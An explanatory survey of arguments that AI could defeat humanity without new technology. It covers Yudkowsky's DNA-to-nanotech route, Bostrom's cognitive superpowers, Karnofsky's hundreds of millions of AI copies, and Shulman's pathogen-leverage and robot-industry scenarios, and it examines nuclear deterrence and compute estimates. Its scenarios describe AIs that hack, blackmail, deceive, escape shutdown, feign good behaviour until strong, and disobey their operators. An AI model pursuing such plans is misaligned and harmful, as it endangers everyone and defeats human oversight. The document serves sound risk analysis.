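# Arguments that AI could prevail over humanity without any novel technology

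## The older argument from new technology, and nuclear deterrence

Since about 2020, several writers on AI risk have argued that AI could overpower humanity without inventing any new weapon. If they are right, does it still matter whether AI could make nuclear arsenals useless?

In the older argument, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, wins by inventing a technology that nobody else has. The usual candidate was molecular nanotechnology: machines of molecular size that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Since 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, Holden Karnofsky, Carl Shulman and others have responded with a restated argument that requires only very many AI systems of roughly human ability, with money, human allies and existing tools. An AI with self-copying molecular machines might be able to ignore nuclear weapons,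 while an AI with existing tools would face the missile submarines and silos that the great powers have relied on for decades to deter one another.

### From intelligence to dominance

The older argument begins with an idea that Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace to I. J. Good. In 1965, Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. Each improvement would help them find the next, and they would soon far surpass human intelligence. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

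Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, explained why the growth might be sudden. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006) compares it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by slowly adding layers of uranium and graphite. Whether the reaction died away or grew depended on whether each fission caused, on average, slightly less or slightly more than one further fission. An AI's improvements to itself might cross a similar threshold, so a smooth build-up could end in a jump. The analogy shows how a jump could happen, but it gives no reason to think that each improvement would lead, on average, to more than one further improvement. Yudkowsky called sharp jumps likely, but presented this as his opinion and admitted that he could not calculate it.

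Yudkowsky argued that a jump in intelligence would bring power, and that people miss this because the word "intelligence" makes them picture a clever professor, when the relevant comparison is between humans and other animals. Humans had no great advantage over lions in teeth or armour, and beat them by inventing a different way to fight. Guns are also a product of human intelligence, so he rejected the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun. He added that no physical law prevents a brain from running a million times faster than ours, and that such a mind would live through a year of thought every 31 seconds.

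That fast mind would still have to act through slow human hands, which looks like a serious brake. Yudkowsky replied that it would spend its centuries of thinking time looking for the shortest route to faster hands. Molecular nanotechnology struck him as a good fit, because K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who developed the idea, had analysed molecular manipulators that would perform more than a million operations a second, and because atoms are a ready supply of identical parts. Yudkowsky then made up a route. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as his institute later became, retold it in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* as a classic story:

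1. The AI solves the protein folding problem well enough to write DNA sequences whose proteins will do chosen jobs in a chemical reaction.
2. It emails the sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order and send it by courier. Some already advertised a turnaround of 72 hours.
3. It pays, blackmails or fools at least one person into receiving the vials and mixing them under set conditions.
4. The proteins form a primitive "wet" nanosystem that accepts instructions from outside, perhaps as patterns of sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
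5. That system builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky guessed that the whole route would take about a week from the moment the AI could solve the protein folding problem. He presented it only as a path he had thought of himself, and reasoned that a mind with thousands of subjective years to think would find a better one. He wrote that once the AI had its molecular machines, it would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure, which are roughly the tools the restated argument relies on.

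Steps 1 to 3 need a hard piece of science, a courier and a dupe. Steps 4 and 5 need a technology that no one has built, and the argument depends almost entirely on them. Yudkowsky (2008) himself gave a reason for doubt in *Total Nano Domination*. He found Drexler's engineering conservative except on debugging, where Drexler assumes that a failed component fails visibly, at once and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer and still need enormous effort to make the bits do what they want. Yudkowsky also observed that self-copying machines are not yet weapons, and that whoever had them would need to do much more design work before being able to govern anyone. A superintelligence is supposed to do that work, so the objection is weaker against the AI in the story than against a team of human engineers. But the story still assumes that thought alone can replace most of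 the trial and error.

A commenter on MIRI's request raised a different objection. In 1920, the commenter wrote, one could have told a story in which an AI takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone more cheaply than any human. On this view, the frightening power in such stories comes from a later technology, and the AI is incidental. MIRI seems to have shared some of this concern. By mid-2014 it was asking for other routes that ordinary scientists would find plausible within fifteen years, with "limited involvement of advanced nanotechnology".

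The same year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which gave the older argument a more general form. Chapter 6 of the book concerns what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers". Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, summarises them as the ability to

- do research on better AI, ending in a system with extraordinary further abilities;
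- hack into software across the world;
- manipulate human psychology;
- quickly generate vast wealth for itself or its human allies;
- plan better than any human, and avoid any takeover attempt that people could detect and stop;
- develop weapons that are quick and cheap to build and strong enough to overpower human militaries.

Nanotechnology is now one possible product of the last of the six superpowers. The other five would help even an AI that never invented a weapon, which is one reason the older and restated arguments are closer than they first appear. Karnofsky calls the superpowers the "standard" argument, then argues that AI of merely human ability would be dangerous enough in large numbers.

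The argument ends in what Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale examines whether each proposed route to it relies on technology widely considered plausible, such as drones, or on a hypothetical breakthrough, such as nanotechnology.

A nuclear example helps to explain the term. In *Superintelligent takeover*, an article for the magazine Dialogue that draws heavily on chapter 5 of Bostrom's book, Walker recalls that the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. It could have enlarged its arsenal, threatened a first strike, carried one out if necessary, and become an unchallengeable world government, which Bostrom calls a singleton. Human considerations held the Americans back, and Walker suggests that an AI in a similar position might face few such barriers.

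A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay asked whether Panama could have conquered the world as the sole nuclear power of 1945. Presumably it could not, since it had neither the factories to make many bombs nor the means to deliver them. The same question of production and delivery applies to any invention that an AI might make. The American nuclear advantage was also temporary. Once the Soviet Union could answer a nuclear attack with one of its own, anyone who wanted a decisive strategic advantage first had to deal with the threat of retaliation.

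### What nuclear deterrence rests on

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an action by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained that nuclear deterrence depends mainly on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still reply with a devastating one. When two rivals both have this capability, striking first is suicidal. The total number of warheads therefore matters less than how many would survive the worst attack the other side could mount.

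States protect their warheads from attack in different ways. The United States has a "triad" of land-based ballistic missiles in hardened silos, missiles on nuclear-powered submarines, and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also use mobile launchers, large trucks that carry missiles by road and can be hidden under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. American politicians thought voters would not accept mobile launchers. An attacker has to find a truck or submarine before striking it, whereas the difficulty with a silo is breaking it open.

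Submarines are the hardest to find. The search area runs to tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies listen for submarines instead. Only low-frequency sound travels far under water, and the ocean distorts it while noise from shipping drowns it out. Engineers also design the hull coatings, propellers and machinery to be quiet. Winter-Levy notes that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect, even for other submarines, that they sometimes collide. By his figure, a single boat may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses even one boat has failed.

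This security has varied over time. Winter-Levy says that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to reach the open ocean. Being able to track submarines weakens only one part of a deterrent. To exploit it, the attacker would have needed to be equally confident about the missiles on land at the same time.

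Lalwani lists three ways to defeat a second strike:

- Destroy the rival's whole arsenal in one attack, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". The attacker must know where every weapon is, including the submarines and the mobile launchers.
- Disable the networks for nuclear command, control and communications, which support the decision to launch and carry the order to the forces in the field. The weapons survive, but nobody can order their use.
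- Build missile defences good enough that the rival can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

A state could combine them. If a first strike leaves only a handful of missiles, the defence has far fewer to stop. The disarming claim is that AI would let one state do any of this to another.

The claim matters so much because nuclear weapons limit how far a stronger state can control a weaker one. Winter-Levy, following the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, says that contests between nuclear states depend less on the balance of power than on which side cares more and will run the greater risk. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States can push Russia only so far on matters that Russia considers vital. If deterrence survives advanced AI, even an enormous lead in wealth and conventional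 arms may not amount to a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed state.

### What the early authors said about nuclear weapons

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland stated the claim outright as early as 1997, about states with nanotechnology. His *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper for a talk, describes a world in which several powers acquire molecular manufacturing and "artificial general intelligence". Older systems, including nuclear weapons, "would become vulnerable to novel forms of attack or neutralization". Gubrud thought a power with advanced nanotechnology could probably become able to disarm "even the present United States with assured impunity".

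Three of the mechanisms Gubrud described serve a disarming strike or missile defence, the first and last items on Lalwani's list. Insect-sized sabotage devices could slip into a rival's territory and, at a set time, swarm onto its weapons or quietly disable them. Once tiny sensors filled the sea, nobody could hide anything as large as a Trident submarine. Self-copying factories could make almost any number of interceptors. That matters because missile defence has always had to be nearly perfect, and because an attacker can set a warhead to explode when intercepted and so blast a hole in the defence. Outside the list, Gubrud also suggested that machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population, perhaps within days, to reduce the damage from surviving warheads.

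AI plays a supporting part in these scenarios, automating the factories while governments give the orders. Gubrud also doubted that the opportunity would arise, since all the scenarios assume that one side races ahead while the other stands still. He thought it implausible that any nation would gain so large a lead, and doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large arsenal even if one did. A threatened state could build more warheads and hide them better. The world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945, and Gubrud estimated that states such as China and India could each reach tens of thousands within a decade or so. With nanotechnology the number could reach millions, and nanomachines would probably tolerate radiation badly. He thought the fear of being disarmed would be enough to start an arms race, whether or not anyone could disarm a rival.

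Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter differs on both counts. The AI itself has the advantage, and the defeat of nuclear forces is only implied. His DNA story does not mention nuclear weapons. He writes that an AI with molecular nanotechnology could potentially "rewrite the solar system unopposed", and that it would act too fast for people to respond. Those people would include missile crews. Elsewhere in the chapter he warns designers of AI against counting on the threat of superior military force. He does mention nuclear weapons when discussing defence, to show how far it lags behind offence. He writes that no shield can deflect a nuclear explosion and that nations depend on "a balance of offensive terror", but says nothing there about AI upsetting that balance.

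Two years later, in *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky discussed the question and left it open. He imagined many countries developing nanotechnology side by side, each with machines that could make first a quarter of their own parts, then half, then nearly all. No country would suddenly gain a monopoly. The old intercontinental missiles would also remain, and he wrote that these "have deterrent effects against crude nanotechnology". By specifying "crude", he allowed for some deterrence in the early years but made no claim about the mature technology. He ended the scenario with the world safe, followed by a question mark in brackets. He then asked how an intelligence report that Russia was a year away from self-replicating machines would affect mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could retaliate after a nuclear attack. He gave no answer, except to doubt that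 society could survive even the prospect.

In Bostrom's argument, as Karnofsky summarises it, weapons overpower "human militaries", a phrase that covers nuclear forces without naming them. The two best-known versions of the older argument, Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's, therefore support the disarming claim only by implication. Gubrud made the claim explicitly, but about governments and with heavy hedging. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it outright about superintelligence in 2024.

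In Yudkowsky's story, nuclear arsenals stop mattering because the AI has molecular machines and everyone else is too slow. He offers no separate argument about submarines, command links or interceptors, so an author who drops the nanotechnology needs another reason for ignoring nuclear weapons.

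## What "without novel technology" rules out

Writers who say that AI could win without novel technology have given up different things. Some drop superintelligence and some drop nanotechnology. At least one suggests that an AI might need no new kind of machine at all. Readers easily run these concessions together, because each makes the story sound less like science fiction, but they limit different parts of it:

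- Without superintelligence, each AI is about as able as a skilled person. It may still invent things.
- Without nanotechnology or a comparable superweapon, the AI may be far cleverer than any person, but its plan cannot depend on inventing one decisive weapon.
- Without new physical technology, the AI may write any software it can, but that software must run on, or steer, kinds of machine that already exist.

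A writer can make one of these concessions without making the others. For example, hundreds of millions of human-level AI scientists would do a great deal of research, and some of it might produce a new weapon. Superintelligence might also exist even if nanotechnology is impossible.

### Who gives up what

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay does not assume superintelligence, but its scenario still includes new weapons. His AIs can do what a person working remotely at a computer can do, and he thinks they would be dangerous because several hundred million of them could run at once. Once they have servers that nobody can shut down, they research advanced weaponry, such as bioweapons, and set up robots to build military equipment. A very large number of ordinary researchers invent the weapons, rather than the one extraordinary mind of the older argument.

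In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo compared a future AI to the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the sixteenth century and wrote that a takeover might be possible "without any new physical technologies at all". The AI might need only better software for piloting military drones, aiming anti-missile defences, breaking into computer networks, analysing military intelligence and producing propaganda. Its advantage in cunning over its opponents would need to be only about as large as Cortés's was over his. Kokotajlo offered this as a possibility and said he was not a historian. Good enough software for aiming anti-missile defences would also affect nuclear deterrence by weakening a rival's ability to retaliate.

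The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, instead defends a version of the old scenario in which a small team's system jumps from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power. In a reply to a reader beneath the essay, he granted for the sake of argument that exotic nanotechnology does not exist. He argued that a superintelligence could still earn or steal a great deal of money, hack into nearly every computer, and get people to do what it wanted by hiring, bribing, persuading, threatening or tricking them. Mainly, it would have them release engineered pandemics and stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence. The reader objected that the AI's robots and chips would still depend on human industry.

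In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carl Shulman said he deliberately emphasised methods needing less technological innovation. But the AIs he describes have gone through a rapid expansion of ability. He expects their biological skills to reach the extreme of what human scientists can do and their design tools to go far past today's, and he assumes they would be at least as skilled as effective human politicians.

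| Author | How able the AI is | What technology it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2006 | Superintelligent | Molecular nanotechnology, which it invents |
| Byrnes, in his 2025 reply | Superintelligent | Hacking, hired or deceived people, engineered pathogens, robots |
| Shulman, interviewed by Patel, 2023 | Well beyond human in many fields | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, robot armies, with as little invention as possible |
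| Karnofsky on Cold Takes, 2022 | Roughly human, in vast numbers | Whatever that many researchers could develop |
| Kokotajlo, 2020 | Somewhat shrewder than its opponents | Existing kinds of hardware with better software |

The claim that human-level AI could win with existing tools makes two concessions, one about the AI's ability and one about its technology. Karnofsky makes one and Byrnes makes the other, so neither can be cited for the whole claim. Kokotajlo comes closest to making both, but in a short passage about what might be possible.

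Other writers draw the line elsewhere. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* dismisses "magical" technologies and relies on "fairly straightforward advances" in drones, cyberweapons, bioweapons and robots, so it allows some new hardware. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* excludes nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement, and the power to persuade anyone of anything. Its author kept suspecting that all three run into physical limits. *What if superintelligence is just weak* answers a sceptic by setting the bar at AI that is smarter and better than people, then adds that disempowering humanity does not take superintelligence. Much of the disagreement about whether a given author has really dropped superintelligence comes from the wide range between AI as good as humans and AI far beyond them.

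### Why writers stopped relying on nanotechnology

In its 2014 *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, MIRI asked what else an AI might do if it had not solved protein folding and had no DNA laboratory to contact. MIRI wanted ways for an AI on an internet-connected computer to gain substantial physical resources or manufacturing ability. It hoped concrete examples would help people prepare, and thought they would probably worry people more than abstract arguments did.

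Much of the restated argument already appears in the replies, which were written six years before Kokotajlo's essay. One reader thought the most likely route was a chain of break-ins. The AI would try a published security flaw on many machines, search each captured one for passwords and signing keys, reach a programmer's workstation at a large software company, and send out an update that gave it control wherever the software ran. Another reader imagined an AI getting rich through a legitimate business, and a third imagined it blackmailing governments with hidden pathogens.

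Sceptics in the same thread also made good points. One doubted that an AI in charge of a company could simply hire scientists and tell them to mass-produce nerve gas. Another argued that wrecking a machine remotely, as the Stuxnet computer worm allegedly did to a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, is very different from making it do something useful for the attacker. A third wrote that MIRI would collect horror stories unless it first stated the AI's goals, what technology the AI could use and how much computing power it needed.

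That last complaint is fair, and what "without novel technology" rules out also changes over time. In 2014, MIRI told readers to do without a solution to protein folding because it was too speculative. By 2023, Shulman could cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, as a sign of how far AI could get in biology even without continual experiments. Designing proteins to do chosen jobs, as Yudkowsky's DNA story requires, is harder than predicting their shapes, but shape prediction had by then become an ordinary research tool.

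Molecular nanotechnology moved much more slowly. In 2021 Yudkowsky began writing about "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that would copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread on high-altitude winds and hide in people's blood until a set time. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examined how close anyone had come to building something like this.

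The nearest attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s. It proposed a machine, perhaps small enough to fit on a desk, that would assemble products atom by atom from simple feedstocks like natural gas or propane. It favoured diamondoid materials, which are stiff and strong like diamond. Its researchers planned to place atoms mechanically on a diamond surface, then assemble complicated structures, then use many tools in parallel to do this, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

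They got stuck on the first step, in which a tool carries a pair of carbon atoms to the surface, leaves them there and withdraws. At that scale, a tool can hold its cargo only by forming a chemical bond with it, and has to break that bond to let go. titotal compares this to a bricklayer who has to glue a hand to the brick, glue the brick to the wall, and then rip the hand away. In one of the project's own simulations, the lower-energy outcome was for the carbon to come away with the tool. Placement failed four times out of five with a germanium tip and every time with a silicon one. A later paper reported that the germanium tip always worked, which titotal found hard to believe. The simulations also showed that two loaded tools would fuse if they met.

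Only one experimental group joined the project, Philip Moriarty's at the University of Nottingham. After ten months it had a few images of the diamond surface, all too poor to show whether an atom had gone where it should. The group moved to silicon, where it had more success, and the collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s. titotal guessed that nanofactories of this kind are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

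*Grey goo is unlikely* raises physical objections to other designs for self-copying machines. A microscopic machine could not build by melting material, as most 3D printers do, because large temperature differences do not last at that scale. A machine made largely of a rare element would struggle to copy itself outside a controlled setting, much as iron shortages often limit algae growth.

All of this counts against particular designs, and against human researchers working on small budgets. Kokotajlo replied to titotal that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem in a few years. He guessed they had about a 50% chance of building some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance of building one made of diamondoid. titotal expected them to fail because experiments would be the bottleneck. AIs that relied on human laboratories would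 work at a human pace, and an automated laboratory would probably take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo thought a couple of years might be enough with an obedient nation's help. Both said they were guessing.

Kokotajlo also said that if nanotechnology took ten years or more, the AIs would probably have better ways of taking over by then. So someone who gives nanotechnology even odds can still leave it out of the argument.

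Shulman noticed that Yudkowsky had begun to speak of engineered organisms that a computer could control. He thought Yudkowsky had changed his examples because some people doubted non-biological nanotechnology. The 2006 story had already used proteins for its first crude machines, so the change keeps the early part of the old route and drops the diamond-like machinery at the end. Shulman said that either technology, if feasible, would make takeover much easier than the methods he had described. He left them aside because people doubted them and because public discussion had neglected the simpler routes.

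Shulman also wanted simple routes because, if a takeover is likely, it should not be very hard to sketch roughly how one could go. Patel raised Yudkowsky's view that nobody can predict how a stronger mind will win, just as a weak chess player cannot foresee the moves that will beat him. Shulman answered that one can still describe how strong players generally win, by building up a position and then converting it into captures. A sketch that relies on nanotechnology is a poor one, because a reader who doubts the technology learns nothing about the rest of the argument.

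### Four cases near the boundary

The first borderline case is a pathogen that an AI designs and makes by known laboratory methods. Shulman singles out bioweapons because they depend more on scientific skill than on equipment such as uranium mines and centrifuges. A rule against only new kinds of equipment would allow the pathogen. But the organism itself would be new, and it would be a superweapon in the ordinary sense, since Shulman says an AI able to kill most people could bargain like a nuclear superpower. Byrnes, having set nanotechnology aside, conceded that viruses are "arguably nanotech". Shulman says the Soviet programme employed something like 50,000 people and did not get very far with the biology of its day. He expects AI to do better with much more advanced biology, which may be right but assumes new technology.

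Mass-produced drones fit the "without novel technology" condition more easily. Factories already make them, and Kokotajlo's AI would supply the piloting software. Shulman argues that better aim can matter enormously. He recalls that casualties ran at roughly 100 to 1 in the opening phases of the American wars against Iraq, and he attributes much of that ratio to weapons that hit their targets. The Americans also had far greater resources, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of better aim. An AI's drones would be new mostly in their number, which depends on who owns the factories.

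An AI could write software to analyse sonar recordings that navies already hold, along with the feeds from microphones already in the sea. This would pass even the strictest rule, because no one would build a new machine. Shulman suggests that AI interpretation of sensor data might reveal where all the missile submarines are, so that an attacker could strike them first. If so, software would do what Gubrud's sea full of tiny sensors was meant to do. But software can extract only what the microphones picked up. Finding a submarine that was too quiet or too distant to leave a trace would take new sensors. Old recordings also show only where a boat was, so an attacker would need live data to know where it is.

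A self-sustaining robot industry would consist of familiar things such as robots, power stations and chip factories, but nobody has yet built one that runs, repairs and enlarges itself without people. Shulman imagines a "seed", a set of facilities that can make parts faster than they wear out, from which an AI could rebuild an economy. He admits that with today's technology the seed would have to be very large, and that a smaller one would need technology the AI had not yet developed. Ruling out new physical technology therefore rules out a seed small enough to hide. A large one would need many human builders, or governments that order it built without realising that it serves the AI.

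These cases suggest reading "without novel technology" to mean that the AI may write any software and improve existing weapons as competent engineers would, but its plan may not depend on a machine that scientists doubt anyone can build. This reading allows an engineered pathogen, though "existing tool" would be a loose description of one.

### What it means to prevail

Karnofsky defines defeat as an outcome in which people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". He excludes subtle manipulation and a public that is merely less well informed. He argues that AIs would succeed if they tried together, and leaves for later essays whether they would try.

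Only the first of his outcomes is extinction. An AI that prevailed might keep people alive, and early on it would have good reason to, since people would be running the power stations. For the same reason, it might achieve much of what it wanted through threats and offers. Shulman describes an AI that holds a deadly pathogen in reserve and promises humanity good treatment if governments leave it alone while it builds robots. He adds that people could not easily tell whether the AI would keep this promise.

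Defeat also differs from a gradual loss of influence. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI, or decide that AIs are people too and share society with them. Shulman excludes such futures when he estimates the chance of a takeover, and counts only cases such as the overthrow of the world's governments "by force or by hook or by crook". In 2023 he put that chance at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. In the 2000s he might have said 10%. Such figures mean little without a definition of the outcome. *Varieties of doom* describes its author's earlier 12% estimate of "doom" from AI, given despite a feeling that the word covered several different ideas.

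A takeover could begin as a gradual loss of control. In one of Karnofsky's scenarios, companies deploy AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, perhaps including some that operate military drones. The AIs mostly behave well while their numbers grow, so outsiders might see only a successful industry. He compares the AIs to a population that doesn't revolt until it sees a real chance of winning.

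Finally, when one state uses AI to dominate another, the winner still has a human government, so AI has not prevailed over humanity. Shulman says that a great power left out of a rapid AI-driven industrial expansion would be "helpless" before one that had gone through it. The disarming claim concerns contests of this kind. A rogue AI has a harder task in one respect, because it has to prevail over the winner too. But its task might be easier in another. Shulman describes a government that gives its largely automated military an order and finds that it does not obey. That AI would not need to find the government's submarines before taking control of its robots.

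Many people expect rival states with rival AIs to keep one another in check. Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable reply to many horror stories about AI and other advances in military technology, but that it fails if the AIs on every side share aims that differ from ours and are willing to cooperate. In that case, he writes, what matters is the total number and resources of the AIs compared with those of humans.

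## How many copies there could be

How many AIs there could be depends on computing power, because every copy, meaning one running instance of a model, takes up chips while it works. Karnofsky's argument on Cold Takes begins by supposing that around 2036 someone builds a single AI able to do a remote worker's job. Set out as premises, the argument continues like this:

1. Training such an AI takes far more computing than running one copy of it.
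2. Its developer can therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year with the computing that went into training.
3. The copies earn money, rent more hardware and learn to use it more efficiently, so their number could soon reach billions.
4. The copies work together against people.
5. They obtain property and servers that nobody can shut down.
6. From there they build, capture or disable enough military equipment to overpower everyone else.
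7. A hostile population with human-like skills, about as large as ours or larger, is a "civilization-level problem".

Karnofsky says the last premise is most of what we need to know. The premises about training, running and growth determine whether such a population could exist. Later sections discuss whether the copies would act together, how they might escape shutdown, and how they would fare against human industry and nuclear-armed states.

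### Karnofsky's sum

Karnofsky took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing that human-level AI would need partly by comparison with the human brain. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. He assumed that training would take about 10³⁰ FLOP (a one followed by thirty zeros) and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The rest is division:

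- 10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time
- 10¹⁶ seconds ÷ 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year ≈ 320 million years

Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million copy-years, so the developer could run 300 million copies for a year or 3.6 billion for a month.

He says 300 million copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion. The first population would therefore be much smaller than ours, so premise 7 depends on the growth in premise 3.

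These comparisons count each copy as one person, but copies can work longer hours. Shulman told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the first half of their 2023 interview, that an AI can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a person. At that rate, 300 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time workers, or a quarter of everyone of working age.

Karnofsky chose both inputs from a very wide range. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. If a copy needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s instead, the computing power used for the same training run could run about 32 million copies. He also assumes a training run that uses ten times as much computing power as Cotra expected anyone to have available in 2036. Karnofsky writes that Cotra's central assumptions together would give more copies than his, because human-level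 AI would then arrive later and after a much larger training run.

### Why cheaper training means fewer copies

Nobody has published an estimate of a training run near 10³⁰ FLOP. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question that opened that September, listed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A year later Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Larger runs may exist, since developers often keep these figures secret.

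With 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10³⁰, the calculation gives 5 × 10¹² seconds, or about 160,000 copy-years. Even with the fourfold allowance for longer working hours, those copies would do the work of fewer than 700,000 people, less than a third of the 2.1 million who work for the world's largest employer.

The result fell by a factor of 2,000 because the calculation divides the computing used for training by the computing needed to run each copy. If human-level AI took no more computing to train than Grok 4 did, a developer could build it with comparatively little hardware, which would run fewer copies. If human-level AI arrives soon and takes little computing to train, this calculation therefore gives a smaller first population, unless each copy also takes less computing to run.

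Training runs have been growing about fivefold a year since 2020, though, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would come a little under five years after Grok 4, or around 2030. Epoch AI has also argued that the growth of computing will slow because bigger projects take longer to build. In its example, a computing cluster that would arrive around 2030 by straight extrapolation would instead arrive around 2035.

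The calculation also assumes that the developer uses its training computers to run copies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls this assumption "irregular" and points out that cloud companies buy most of their chips to serve customers. A chip also can't be used to train the next model while it is running copies. A developer that rents its computers would have to pay for them again, although if it had raised the money for a speculative project, it could presumably raise as much again once the project worked.

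But the sum can also be far too low, because companies have much more computing power than they use for any one training run. It makes more sense to count their chips. Running at a tenth of their top speed, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do about 20 times as much arithmetic in a year as was used to train Grok 4.

### Counting from the chips

Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in units of the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if a chip takes three months to install, or 12 million if it takes six.

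Estimating how many copies the chips could run requires the speed of an H100. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo and colleagues, rates the chip at about 15,800 on the scale that American export controls use. That scale multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Dividing the rating by eight, for 8-bit numbers, gives roughly 2,000 trillion operations per second, or 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Sixteen million such chips could do about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP/s.

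In practice, chips never run language models at top speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. In an estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI assumed that chips reach between 5% and 30% of their top speed. The last column below uses 10%.

| Computing needed to run one copy | Copies for a year, from a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Copies at once on the world's AI chips, top speed | Copies at once on the same chips, 10% of top speed |
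|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 1.6 million | 3.2 billion | 320 million |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 160,000 | 320 million | 32 million |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 16,000 | 32 million | 3.2 million |

Running the 300 million copies that Karnofsky gives to a single developer would have taken nearly every AI chip in the world at the end of 2025, at full capacity. No developer had close to that many chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30%. It also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total. With OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the estimate in the table's middle row and last column falls to about 3.4 million copies.

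The computing power each copy needs matters as much as the number of chips. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, was producing about 19 trillion tokens (short words or pieces of words) a day. A person thinks at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 80 million "digital workers".

That count is too high if the model uses more tokens than a person to do the same job. In tests by the research organisation METR, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person one hour. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the count to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. These figures already count eight-hour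 workers, so the fourfold allowance for longer hours does not apply again.

Epoch AI also used an older method, dividing the same chips' output by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a common guess for the human brain, and got only about 100,000 workers. The two estimates differ because they assume different amounts of compute per worker. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP to produce a token, so a copy thinking at a human pace needs only about 1 to 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Including the extra tokens used on software tasks widens the range to roughly 3 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁴. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ is near the top of that range, so it looks cautious by the standard of today's models, though a model that could do everything a remote worker does might be larger and need more compute.

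A more recent estimate is based on memory, which often limits how many users a chip can serve. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents (AIs that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves) at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient models that anyone can download. The world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025. If it grew at that rate for two more years, the table's 32 million would become about 290 million, which is above Epoch AI's range for the most advanced models but far below its estimate for the efficient ones.

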